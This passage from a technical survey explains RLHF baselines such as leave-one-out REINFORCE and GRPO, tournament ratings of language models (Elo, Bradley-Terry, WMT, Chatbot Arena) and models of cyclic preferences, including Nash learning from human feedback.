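where $R$ is the reward, including any KL penalty, and $b$ is a baseline. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average update unchanged but can make it much less noisy. If all rewards lay between 100 and 102, for example, an update without a baseline would push up every response it sampled, and the small differences would emerge only after a great many samples.

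In 2019, Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed sampling $k$ responses to the same input and using the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each. If four responses earn 2, 1, 0 and 0, their baselines are 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1. Subtracting these from the rewards gives update weights of 1.67, 0.33, −1 and −1.

Early RLHF teams used PPO, which adds a critic (a network that predicts the reward from an unfinished response) and a clipping rule that keeps each update small. Researchers developed such measures for agents that start out behaving randomly, for which noisy updates can be destructive. Ahmadian and colleagues, at Cohere, argued that a language model doesn't need them, because it is already competent when this training begins and puts most of its probability on a few plausible next tokens.

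Their experiments with PPO supported this. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results. Relying more on the critic to reduce noise lowered the final reward. They then dropped the critic and treated a whole response as a single action, since the reward model scores only complete responses.

The table gives the share of test prompts for which GPT-4 preferred each method's response to the one in the dataset. The Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters and the Llama model 7 billion.

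| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Anthropic dialogues, Pythia | Anthropic dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out, $k=4$ | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out, $k=2$ | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, $k=4$ | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, token by token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
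| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

With four samples, leave-one-out REINFORCE beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The paper's headline range of 3.2 to 20.3 points is for the token-by-token policy gradient, though the table lists 2.8 to 20.3.

The largest of these gaps is probably due more to that PPO run than to PPO in general. On the dialogues, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote 16.5 tokens per answer on average, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out REINFORCE and 104.4 for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, prefers longer and more repetitive summaries than people do, so very short answers may have been at a disadvantage. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check their results with human judges. The two papers also report different results for PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries, where DPO led by about four points in 2023 and trailed by one in 2024. Differences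 of this size may depend on the models and on how carefully each team tuned PPO. The gain from four samples over a moving-average baseline is better evidence for the leave-one-out method because that comparison doesn't involve PPO.

Ahmadian and colleagues credited both Williams and Kool, so this was not a rediscovery. They presented their work as a return to an older method that researchers had set aside for reasons that no longer applied. The method soon became a standard choice. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, listed it beside PPO as a popular way to do RLHF, and used it with four samples to study racial bias.

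GRPO, the DeepSeek method behind R1, uses nearly the same baseline. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response itself, from each response's reward. For rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the differences are 1.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75. Each difference is three quarters of the corresponding leave-one-out weight. For $k$ responses the factor is $(k-1)/k$, which a slightly higher learning rate would offset.

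GRPO differs in that its original form also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which here gives 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. This magnifies small differences, so two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 are pushed apart as strongly as two with rewards of 0 and 1. That matters little when a program marks answers right or wrong, but with a reward model, a small difference may be mostly noise.

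Under either baseline, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward. A group also requires several attempts from the same starting point. This is easy for a math problem, but de Vries and colleagues point out that it is often impractical for agents that work in live services or security sandboxes, where each attempt changes the system. PPO's critic would remove the need for repeated attempts, but it requires keeping a second model in memory. De Vries and colleagues avoid both requirements by ranking stored attempts.

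## Rating language models by tournament

Developers also compare finished language models, usually by having people vote between two models' answers to the same prompt. Turning the votes into a ranking is hard when the models have faced different opponents. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo solved this problem for chess players in 1929.

Suppose A has won 5 of 10 games against B, B has won 8 of 10 against C, and D has won 6 of 10 against C. D has won 60% of its games and A only 50%, but D has played only C, the weakest of the four. Under Zermelo's model, now called the Bradley–Terry model, A and B have equal scores. B beats C at odds of 4 to 1, and D beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1. A should therefore beat D at odds of 4 to 1.5, or 73% of the time, although they have not played each other.

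Zermelo's method chooses scores so that each player's expected number of wins against the opponents they faced equals their actual number. When every pair of players has met equally often, the scores rank the players in the same order as a count of wins. The scores are more useful than a count when the schedule is uneven, provided that chains of results connect all the players.

### One game at a time

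Zermelo's method needs every result in one place, and each new game changes everyone's score. Arpad Elo's system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, needs only the current ratings of the two players. It predicts A's result as

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. After the game, A's rating changes to

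$$R_A+K(S_A-E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating.

This update is one step of gradient descent on the pairwise logistic loss. Setting $s=R\,\ln(10)/400$ converts ratings to Bradley–Terry scores and makes $E_A=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$. The loss for one game is RankNet's, with $S_A$ as the target probability, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta(S_A-E_A)$ to A's score. In rating points, this change is $173.7\,\eta\,(S_A-E_A)$, which is Elo's update with $K=173.7\,\eta$. The common choice of $K=32$ corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.18.

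Elo's system updates ratings after each game and never revisits old games, so the order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose two players start at 1500 with $K=32$ and win one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. The first winner now has a 54.6% chance of winning the second game, and so drops 17.5 points by losing it. The second winner ends at about 1501.5 and the first at about 1498.5. A joint fit to both games rates them equally.

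Longer streaks make the effect worse. With $K=32$, if A wins ten games in a row and B then wins the next ten, B ends about 130 points ahead, with a predicted 68% chance of winning the next game. That may be sensible for people, since B may have improved, but it is an error for two unchanging programs. With $K=4$ the gap would be only about 4 points, but new players would take a long time to reach their proper rating. A newcomer rated 200 points too low gains about one point per game at first with $K=4$, and about eight with $K=32$.

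Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from 1995, addresses this trade-off by storing a second number for each player, the rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The deviation shrinks as the player completes games and grows during long absences. A newcomer with a deviation of 350 who beats an established player of the same rating gains about 175 points, while a player with a deviation of 50 gains about 7 for the same win. Beating an opponent whose rating is uncertain raises a player's rating less, because the win is weaker evidence of the player's strength.

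Microsoft researchers developed TrueSkill for the Xbox Live gaming service, where people often play in teams. TrueSkill describes each player's skill by a normal distribution, whose mean is the skill estimate and whose standard deviation measures its uncertainty. A player's performance in a game is skill plus random noise, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. If two teams' performances differ by less than a set margin, the model predicts a draw, much as in Rao and Kupper's model of ties. After a game, the least certain ratings change most. Both systems still process games in sequence, but their rating updates shrink as evidence accumulates, so late games do not automatically outweigh early ones.

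### Translation competitions

Machine translation researchers were ranking translation systems from pairwise judgments well before chatbots were common. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition. Judges used to rank five translations of a sentence at a time. Each ranking gives ten pairs, and a typical language track collected between 5,000 and 20,000 of them. In *Models of Translation Competitions*, Hopkins and May (2013) recount how the organizers struggled to turn these pairs into a ranking of the systems.

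For several years, WMT scored each system by the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. In 2011, Ondřej Bojar and colleagues pointed out that anyone could exploit this rule by entering the same system twice. Suppose two equally good systems, A and B, each win a third of their comparisons and tie the rest. Both score 2/3. If B's developers also enter an exact copy of B, the two copies always tie, so B's score rises to 5/6 while A's stays at 2/3.

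The proposed remedy was to ignore ties and divide wins by wins plus losses. Lopez (2012) objected that a system could still score lower because it met strong opponents more often than its rivals did. This is the problem in Zermelo's example, where D looks better than A. More ranking rules followed, and in 2012 the organizers published five different rankings for English–German translation with no guidance on which to trust. They also removed human translations from the comparisons, because judges strongly preferred them and a system looked worse if it happened to be compared with them often.

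Hopkins and May proposed choosing between methods by testing how well each predicted held-out judgments. In their most successful model, each system has an ability, the quality of its individual translations varies around that ability, and the judge perceives that quality with some noise. The judge declares a tie if two translations seem close enough. They noted that the model strongly resembled those of Thurstone and of Bradley, Terry and Luce.

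This model predicted the 2010 and 2011 judgments best. On the 2012 data, which contained no human translations, simpler methods based on average results did nearly as well. That suggests its main advantage was correcting for uneven opposition. It also worked well with unreliable judges. Crowd workers agreed with one another only 46.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for translation specialists, yet the model trained on the crowd workers' judgments performed almost as well as a simpler method trained on the specialists' judgments.

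WMT used TrueSkill for its rankings from 2014 to 2016, according to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics*. WMT's 2015 slides credit Hopkins and May, a 2014 paper by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, and TrueSkill's inventors. TrueSkill predicted judgments better than the earlier models and required fewer judgments because it could direct judges toward informative pairs.

The organizers nevertheless called a complete ranking "somewhat bogus", because many of the systems used similar technology and performed almost equally well. They recomputed the ranking on 1,000 random resamples of the data, discarded each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, and used the remaining ranges to group systems into clusters.

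In 2017, WMT switched to direct scoring, in which raters grade one translation at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. Tournament ratings only show which systems are better than others, while direct scores also indicate whether any of them is good. Direct scoring needs no rating model, and the work grows with the number of systems instead of the number of pairs. Organizers could also check raters by including deliberately damaged translations and seeing whether they received lower scores. The switch carried little risk, because direct scores had ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the old method in a 2016 trial.

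Some raters are stricter than others, so WMT subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided by their standard deviation. If one rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, an 85 from the first and a 70 from the second both become +1. This works only if raters see comparable samples of translations. A rater who sees mostly excellent ones has a high average, and subtracting it penalizes good systems. Chance, which worried Lopez, can therefore still affect the rankings through which translations each rater receives. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, warned that WMT's changing procedures had moved away from their original statistical assumptions, which put the validity of its rankings in question.

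### Chatbot Arena

The research group LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023 and had 4,700 votes on nine models after about a week. The launch announcement set out three requirements for a rating system. It had to work without votes on every pair of models, place a new model after relatively few votes, and produce a single ranking. The group chose the Elo system, noting its use in chess and by Anthropic. The highest-rated model, Vicuna-13B, had 1169 points and the lowest had 858, which implies an 86% chance that Vicuna-13B would win a matchup between the two.

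The group soon encountered the order problem. It tried to find a $K$ that kept ratings stable but still let new models rise quickly, then settled on shuffling the votes 1,000 times and calculating Elo ratings for each order. Averaging across orders made the ratings stable, but the confidence intervals taken from the spread between shuffles were too wide, because they measured how much online Elo varies with the order of votes. In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Meriem Boubdir and colleagues at Cohere found that the order of comparisons and the number of shuffles could change rankings drastically.

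In December 2023, *Chatbot Arena* switched from Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit of all the votes together. Its operators explained that they had the complete history of votes, so they did not need the Elo method, which chess federations could use with scattered records. They added that most models did not change over time, so recent votes deserved no extra weight. The new ratings were close to the old averages, and the ranking hardly changed. The main improvement was that the confidence intervals were now correctly wider for models with fewer votes. The site kept the Elo scale, and many people still call its Bradley–Terry scores "Elo ratings".

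The assumption that models do not change also meant that each version of a model should be rated as a separate player. The leaderboard had combined the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Rated separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap equivalent to the March version winning 57% of the time. The operators could not tell whether users really preferred the older version, since the voters or prompts might have changed and the older version had never been compared with some newer models. They put it back on the site to collect more votes.

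Among other refinements, the 2024 paper on *Chatbot Arena* weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of selecting that pair of models, so that all pairs counted equally even though some were compared more often. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the weights would make no difference given enough votes. When it is only approximate, a language model's score depends partly on which models it is compared with, and the weights keep uneven pairing from skewing the scores.

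The paper also ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own, so models may share a rank when the votes don't clearly distinguish them. WMT's clusters had served the same purpose. A rule for choosing informative pairs reduced the number of votes needed to estimate win rates to a given precision from 6,800 to 4,400. For Bradley–Terry scores, it reduced the number only from 17,200 to 16,400.

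To check the votes, the researchers had graduate students judge some of the same answers and look up facts. Visitors agreed with these experts 73–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. Most of the difference came from visitors who missed factual errors. These mistakes make the rating gaps between models smaller. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, a lead of 254 Elo points, while the two experts' choices correspond to leads of 370 and 329 points.

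| | WMT | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Five translations, ranked | Two answers, with one vote |
| Early method | Share of comparisons won | Online Elo, 2023 |
| Statistical model | TrueSkill, 2014–2016 | Bradley–Terry, from December 2023 |
| Systems too close to separate | Clusters from 1,000 resamples | Shared ranks from confidence intervals |
| Next change | Direct scores, from 2017 | Adjustment for style, from August 2024 |

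Despite these parallels, the 2024 paper cites Bradley and Terry, Elo, Rao and Kupper, and Liu's textbook on learning to rank, but no work from WMT. The group's earlier paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), cites none of WMT's ranking papers either. It cites Sakaguchi only for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The group may have arrived at the same solutions independently, but missing citations alone cannot establish that.

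*GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024), one of the leaderboards that followed Chatbot Arena, rated image and video generators. It copied Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry fit so that the ratings would not depend on the order of votes. The ratings were imprecise because there were only about 9,000 votes across three tasks. The second-placed video model trailed the leader by 42 points, with a margin of error of 71.

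It is less clear that a joint fit predicts votes better. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods on 244,978 Arena votes. When model A usually beat B, and B usually beat C, the Bradley–Terry ranking kept the three in that order 77% of the time, against 68% for Elo and 57% for Glicko. But Elo and Glicko predicted held-out votes better than Bradley–Terry, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.90 and 0.88 against 0.82.

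The researchers say Bradley–Terry scored low partly because it overestimates strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, for which they report an F1 of 0.82 with Bradley–Terry and 0.95 with Elo. These figures are puzzling because GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of its decisive votes, so always predicting that it would win gives an F1 of 0.86. A method that uses only the two models' ratings could hardly do better. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for returning to online Elo.

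### Long answers and the white pieces

People often prefer longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced "style control", which adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j+\gamma\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ lists the differences in length and formatting between the two answers, and $\gamma$ holds the weights that voters appear to give them. The fit estimates $\gamma$ together with the models' scores. Length mattered far more than formatting. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

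Statisticians had made similar adjustments for decades. In 1977, Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to cases where the order of presentation affects the choice, such as a taste test in which the first sample has an advantage. In chess, White moves first and scores about 55% against an equal opponent, an advantage worth about 35 Elo points. Adding a constant for White to the difference between the players' ratings removes this advantage from the ratings. Springall's features determined each item's score, whereas style control gives each model its own score and uses features to describe a particular comparison.

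The fit can separate style from strength only if style varies. If one model's answers were always twice as long as its rival's, votes between them could not show whether people liked the length or the content. The estimate of $\gamma$ has to come from other pairs, or from prompts where the usual length difference shrinks or reverses. The same $\gamma$ then applies to all models and prompts, although extra length may improve an explanation but annoy readers in a reply to a yes-or-no question.

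The comparison with chess is also limited, because organizers assign the white pieces but a language model produces its own style. In the beach example, the fuller summary was longer because it kept more facts from the post, so adjusting for length may remove some of the credit for including them. A style-controlled rating estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Someone choosing a model will get the answers as written, so the unadjusted rating may be more relevant, unless voters reward length that they would not want in daily use.

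### Choosing which scores to publish

A Bradley–Terry fit solves WMT's problem with duplicate entries, since two copies that always tie with each other gain nothing. It does not prevent a developer from testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models and about 2 million Arena votes, and found that Arena had allowed a few companies to do this. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

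Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, compared with about 8 points with three versions. If the versions differ in quality, testing legitimately helps the developer find a better one, but a rating based on the votes used to pick it still overstates its strength. New votes collected after the choice would give an unbiased rating. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and limiting private tests, for example to three versions at a time.

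They also found that some models appeared far more often than others. The highest daily sampling rate for models from OpenAI or Google was 34%, about ten times the highest for the Allen Institute for AI. Companies whose models appear more often collect more user prompts that they can train on. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard draws its prompts from the same source, so this result alone does not show whether the model also improved at other tasks.

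The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model is never compared directly with newer ones, so its position relative to them depends on chains of shared opponents. If users' prompts change in the meantime, those chains combine results from different kinds of prompts, which violates the Bradley–Terry assumption that each model's strength is fixed. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary ones. Unlike the Arena papers, theirs mentions WMT, as an early example of a benchmark that shaped its field.

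Voters can also change, but this seems to affect comparisons less than absolute judgments. In their 2026 study of rising "both are bad" votes, Chen and colleagues also found no trend during 2024 in the stronger model's share of decisive votes. The models improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 Elo points. Yet across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was about the same at the start and the end, at 19.4% and 20.6%.

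Tournaments have an advantage over WMT's direct scores, at least for comparisons across time. If raters' standards rise as the technology improves, a score of 80 one year may indicate lower quality than an 80 the next. Including some unchanged systems in every round can correct for this. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate the monthly drift, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

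### Tournaments in training and search

Developers also hold tournaments between responses from a single model. The simplest is a round robin, in which a judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt and each response's reward is its share of wins. The LiPO team labeled its training lists in nearly the same way. In 2024, Gokul Swamy and colleagues used the share of wins within a group of sampled responses as a reward for reinforcement learning.

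If four responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The average is always one half, whether the responses are all excellent or all poor, so these rewards cannot show whether the policy is improving overall. Training does not require that information, because methods such as leave-one-out REINFORCE use only the differences between rewards within a group. A tournament also produces winners when the responses are equally good. If four solutions are all correct, a program that checks answers supplies no training signal, but a judge forced to choose between them supplies one that might be mostly noise.

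Another option is to compare every response with one fixed opponent, such as the reference model's answer. This takes fewer comparisons, but it becomes uninformative once the policy nearly always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of winning. Measuring a gap to a given precision therefore takes about five times as many comparisons when $p$ is 95% as when it is 50%. Kargi and Salinas made a related argument for rating models against many opponents.

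The choice of judge can matter even more. On Arena-Hard, which uses language models as judges, Kargi and Salinas report that Gemini 2.5 ranked second with a 79% win rate under one judge and eighth with a 49% win rate under another. A policy trained on these judgments would learn the preferences of whichever judge the developers chose.

The number of comparisons in a round robin grows quickly with the number of responses. Sixteen responses require 120 comparisons, while a knockout tournament needs only 15 to find a winner but is far less reliable. If the best response leads each of the others by one point, it wins each comparison 73% of the time and all four rounds only 29% of the time. Repeating each comparison helps only if the judge's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

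Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses Elo ratings to guide its search for research hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts at 1200. Language models compare hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate, and the system spends more effort on those with high ratings. To check the ratings, Google used difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated responses were more often correct. That is encouraging, but the models may judge less reliably when nobody yet knows the answer, as with a new hypothesis.

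Chatbot Arena's reasons for leaving online Elo apply here too. A written hypothesis does not change between matches, and the system has the full record of results. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that record would remove the effect of match order, and the confidence intervals would show which hypotheses need more comparisons.

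## Preferences that no single score can represent

More votes improve a Bradley–Terry ranking only if some ranking fits the votes. Suppose people prefer response A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. If labelers compare every pair equally often, each response wins 60% of its comparisons with one rival and 40% with the other, or half overall. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

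In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proved that giving each item a single score can reproduce a table of win rates only if the log odds around every loop of three items add up to zero. Here the log odds are 0.41 for each pair in the loop and add up to 1.22. The problem is hard to detect from the training loss, which averages 0.693 per comparison and would fall only to 0.673 if a model correctly predicted the 60% win rates.

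Like Chatbot Arena's ratings, the fitted scores depend on which pairs people compare. If nobody compared A with C, the fit would rank A above B above C and predict that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Munos, Valko and colleagues proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that this dependence arises whenever a Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly. A reward model's ideal scores can therefore change when the policy's responses change, even if nobody's preferences have.

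*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) emphasizes that single scores can fail even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A beats each rival more often than not, but B wins more comparisons in total, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

### One person or many

One person can have cyclic preferences when responses differ in more than one way. Suppose a reader comparing two of the beach summaries prefers the shorter one unless the longer one has at least two more facts. Summary A has 10 words and two facts, B has 20 words and three facts, and C has 30 words and four facts. The reader picks A over B and B over C, because one extra fact is not enough, but picks C over A for its two extra facts. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied choices of this kind in 1969. *Preference modeling with context-dependent salient features*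 (2020) argues that such choices are systematic, not noise, because they depend on which items people are comparing.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks three responses C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If 40% of votes were cast at random, each majority would shrink from 67% to 60%, as in the first example. The Marquis de Condorcet analyzed this paradox in the eighteenth century. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections.

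Votes on separate pairs do not show whether a cycle comes from one person's preferences or from disagreement within a group. Whole rankings, like InstructGPT's, rule out a cycle within one labeler's ranking but not across the group. The difference matters to developers because each member of a divided group has a favorite, so personalized models could satisfy everyone, whereas a model of rater reliability might classify some members as careless. The reader of the beach summaries has no favorite and would trade each of the three for one of the others.

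### Several numbers for each response

In 1977, the statistician John Gower published a way to analyze tables in which the entry for $i$ against $j$ is minus the entry for $j$ against $i$. Log odds have this property. His method places each item at a point $(a_i,b_i)$ in a plane and approximates each entry by

$$a_ib_j-b_ia_j.$$

This is twice the area of the triangle between the two points and the origin, with a sign that depends on the direction of travel. Complicated tables need several planes, whose contributions are added together, but one plane is enough for the 60% cycle. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.68, the formula gives log odds of 0.41 for every link in the cycle. If instead every item has $b=1$, the formula reduces to $a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

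Later models use the same expression, shown here with one plane.

| Model | Log odds that $i$ beats $j$ |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | $s_i-s_j$ |
| Blade-chest, inner-product version (2016) | $a_ib_j-b_ia_j$, with $s_i-s_j$ as an optional addition |
| Multidimensional Elo (2018) | $s_i-s_j+a_ib_j-b_ia_j$ |
| General Preference Model (2024) | $a_ib_j-b_ia_j$ |

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims, who had earlier worked on learning from clicks, designed the blade-chest model for games and other matchups. The "blade" $a$ represents a player's attack, and the "chest" $b$ represents their defense. In multidimensional Elo, Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind required the extra coordinates to be orthogonal to the ratings, so that they describe only what the ratings miss. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), another team reached the same approach independently.

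Balduzzi and colleagues tested their model on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network, and the third was Zen.

| Matchup | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

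Elo predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three matchups. Multidimensional Elo predicted all three correctly, but it used three numbers per program to describe only 28 pairings, so we would expect a closer fit.

According to *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), little is known about how many planes a blade-chest model should use. These models are also difficult to fit because their objective can have several local optima. Statisticians are still working on such models, for example in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025).

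The General Preference Model computes the coordinates from the text of the prompt and response, as a reward model computes its score. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present it as a less compute-intensive alternative to models that read two responses together. Those models can also represent cycles, but they need a separate pass for each pair, while the General Preference Model needs only one per response. It also avoids the order problem those models have, as Tesauro's mirror-image network did.

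Zhang and colleagues credit their immediate source, Balduzzi and colleagues, with similar results on which preferences the formula can represent. They cite neither Gower nor Chen and Joachims, so readers who follow the citation to Balduzzi and colleagues may not learn that statisticians had used the same geometry four decades earlier.

To test whether the General Preference Model can learn cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They switched criteria between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got 50–63% right. No set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum, although the researchers liken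 the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. The experiment shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria.

On RewardBench, the General Preference Model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench tests only isolated pairs, so it contains no explicit cycles. The gains may come from the larger output layer or from other differences in training.

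The team then trained policies with both kinds of model and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results. In all 12 comparisons, the policy trained with the General Preference Model had the higher win rate and wrote longer answers. After an adjustment for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from the judge favoring long answers.

### A mixture that no alternative beats

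Predicting comparisons still leaves open which response a policy should give. If it always gives A, people would usually have preferred C. In 1965, Germain Kreweras proposed settling such cases in elections by a lottery, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. The lottery's probabilities are chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average. Social choice theorists call this a maximal lottery. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues introduced the same solution to machine learning in 2015 as the "von Neumann winner". In the language of policies, it is a $\pi^*$ for which

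$$P(\pi^*\text{ beats }\pi)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,$$

where each policy draws a response at random and a person compares the two. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one such policy exists.

In the 60% cycle, the von Neumann winner gives each response a third of the time. If one response beats every other more than half the time, the winner always gives that response. Uneven cycles can produce less intuitive results. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, while B still beats C and C still beats A 60% of the time. A wins the most comparisons overall, but the winner gives A and B only 17% of the time each and C 67% of the time, because C beats A. This makes sense in a contest, where an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. A chatbot user usually sees one answer and no rival, so it is less clear why the chatbot should give C so often.

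The approach has a practical advantage when a comparison includes near-copies. Adding a copy of B to the 60% cycle gives A an extra opponent that it usually beats, so A moves to the top of a Bradley–Terry ranking. The mixture still gives A and C a third each, and the two copies of B share the remaining third. Balduzzi and colleagues used this property in Nash averaging, an evaluation method that ignores duplicates, and noted that it is related to von Neumann winners. Extra coordinates alone do not prevent duplicates from affecting the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate multidimensional Elo by adding copies.

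Munos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, brought the same solution to language models in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. They train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts which one people would choose. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player could improve by changing only their own. Each player also pays a KL penalty, with weight τ, for departing from the reference model. The equilibrium policy satisfies

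$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\text{ beats }\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

The equilibrium policy has the same form as the closed-form solution from KL control, with a win rate in place of the reward. Because the win rate depends on the policy itself, finding the equilibrium takes repeated updates. The Nash-MD algorithm trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the reference model. In a simplified setting, the latest policy provably converges to the equilibrium. With many older algorithms, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing that many language models would take a lot of space.

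Related methods differ mainly in the opponent the policy is trained against. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used a fixed policy as the opponent. This removes the cycle because each response then has a single win rate, but the result depends on which opponent is chosen. In the 60% cycle, A does best against a policy that always gives B, while C does best against one that always gives A.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution serves diverse groups better. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common and their preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward always gives one response, and a tiny change in the population makes it switch to another. The Nash solution continues to give each response about a third of the time. However, the example omits the KL penalty from RLHF. If the type shares are 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3%, the highest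 and lowest rewards differ by only 0.04, so a penalty with β = 1 would keep the policy close to an evenly divided reference policy.

In a summarization experiment judged by PaLM 2, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF policy 60% of the time, while plain self-play beat it 49% of the time. The researchers did not claim this showed their method was better, because they had not tuned the two approaches thoroughly and each used a different learned model of preference.

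Their paper cites von Neumann's theorem but not Kreweras, Fishburn or Dudík. The solution follows directly from the theorem if you treat a table of preferences as a game, so they could plausibly have derived it independently. Zhang and colleagues do cite Dudík and use the name "von Neumann winner", which connects their work to some of the earlier research.

### When a higher score means fewer wins

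Munos and colleagues also showed that the choice between maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can matter even when a Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a poor, a fair and a good response have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. The good response beats the poor one 90% of the time and the fair one 82% of the time, and the fair one beats the poor one 67% of the time. A policy that can choose freely among the three should always give the good response, whether it is maximizing reward or win rate.

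Now require the policy to give the poor response exactly twice as often as the good one. A model might face a similar constraint if its boldest answers were right only a third of the time and it could not tell which ones. The policy can gamble, with an average score of $2.20/3=0.73$, or always give the fair response, which scores 0.69. The gamble has the higher expected score, but the fair response beats it with probability

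$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac23+\tfrac13\times\tfrac{2}{11}=\tfrac{50}{99}\approx50.5\%.$$

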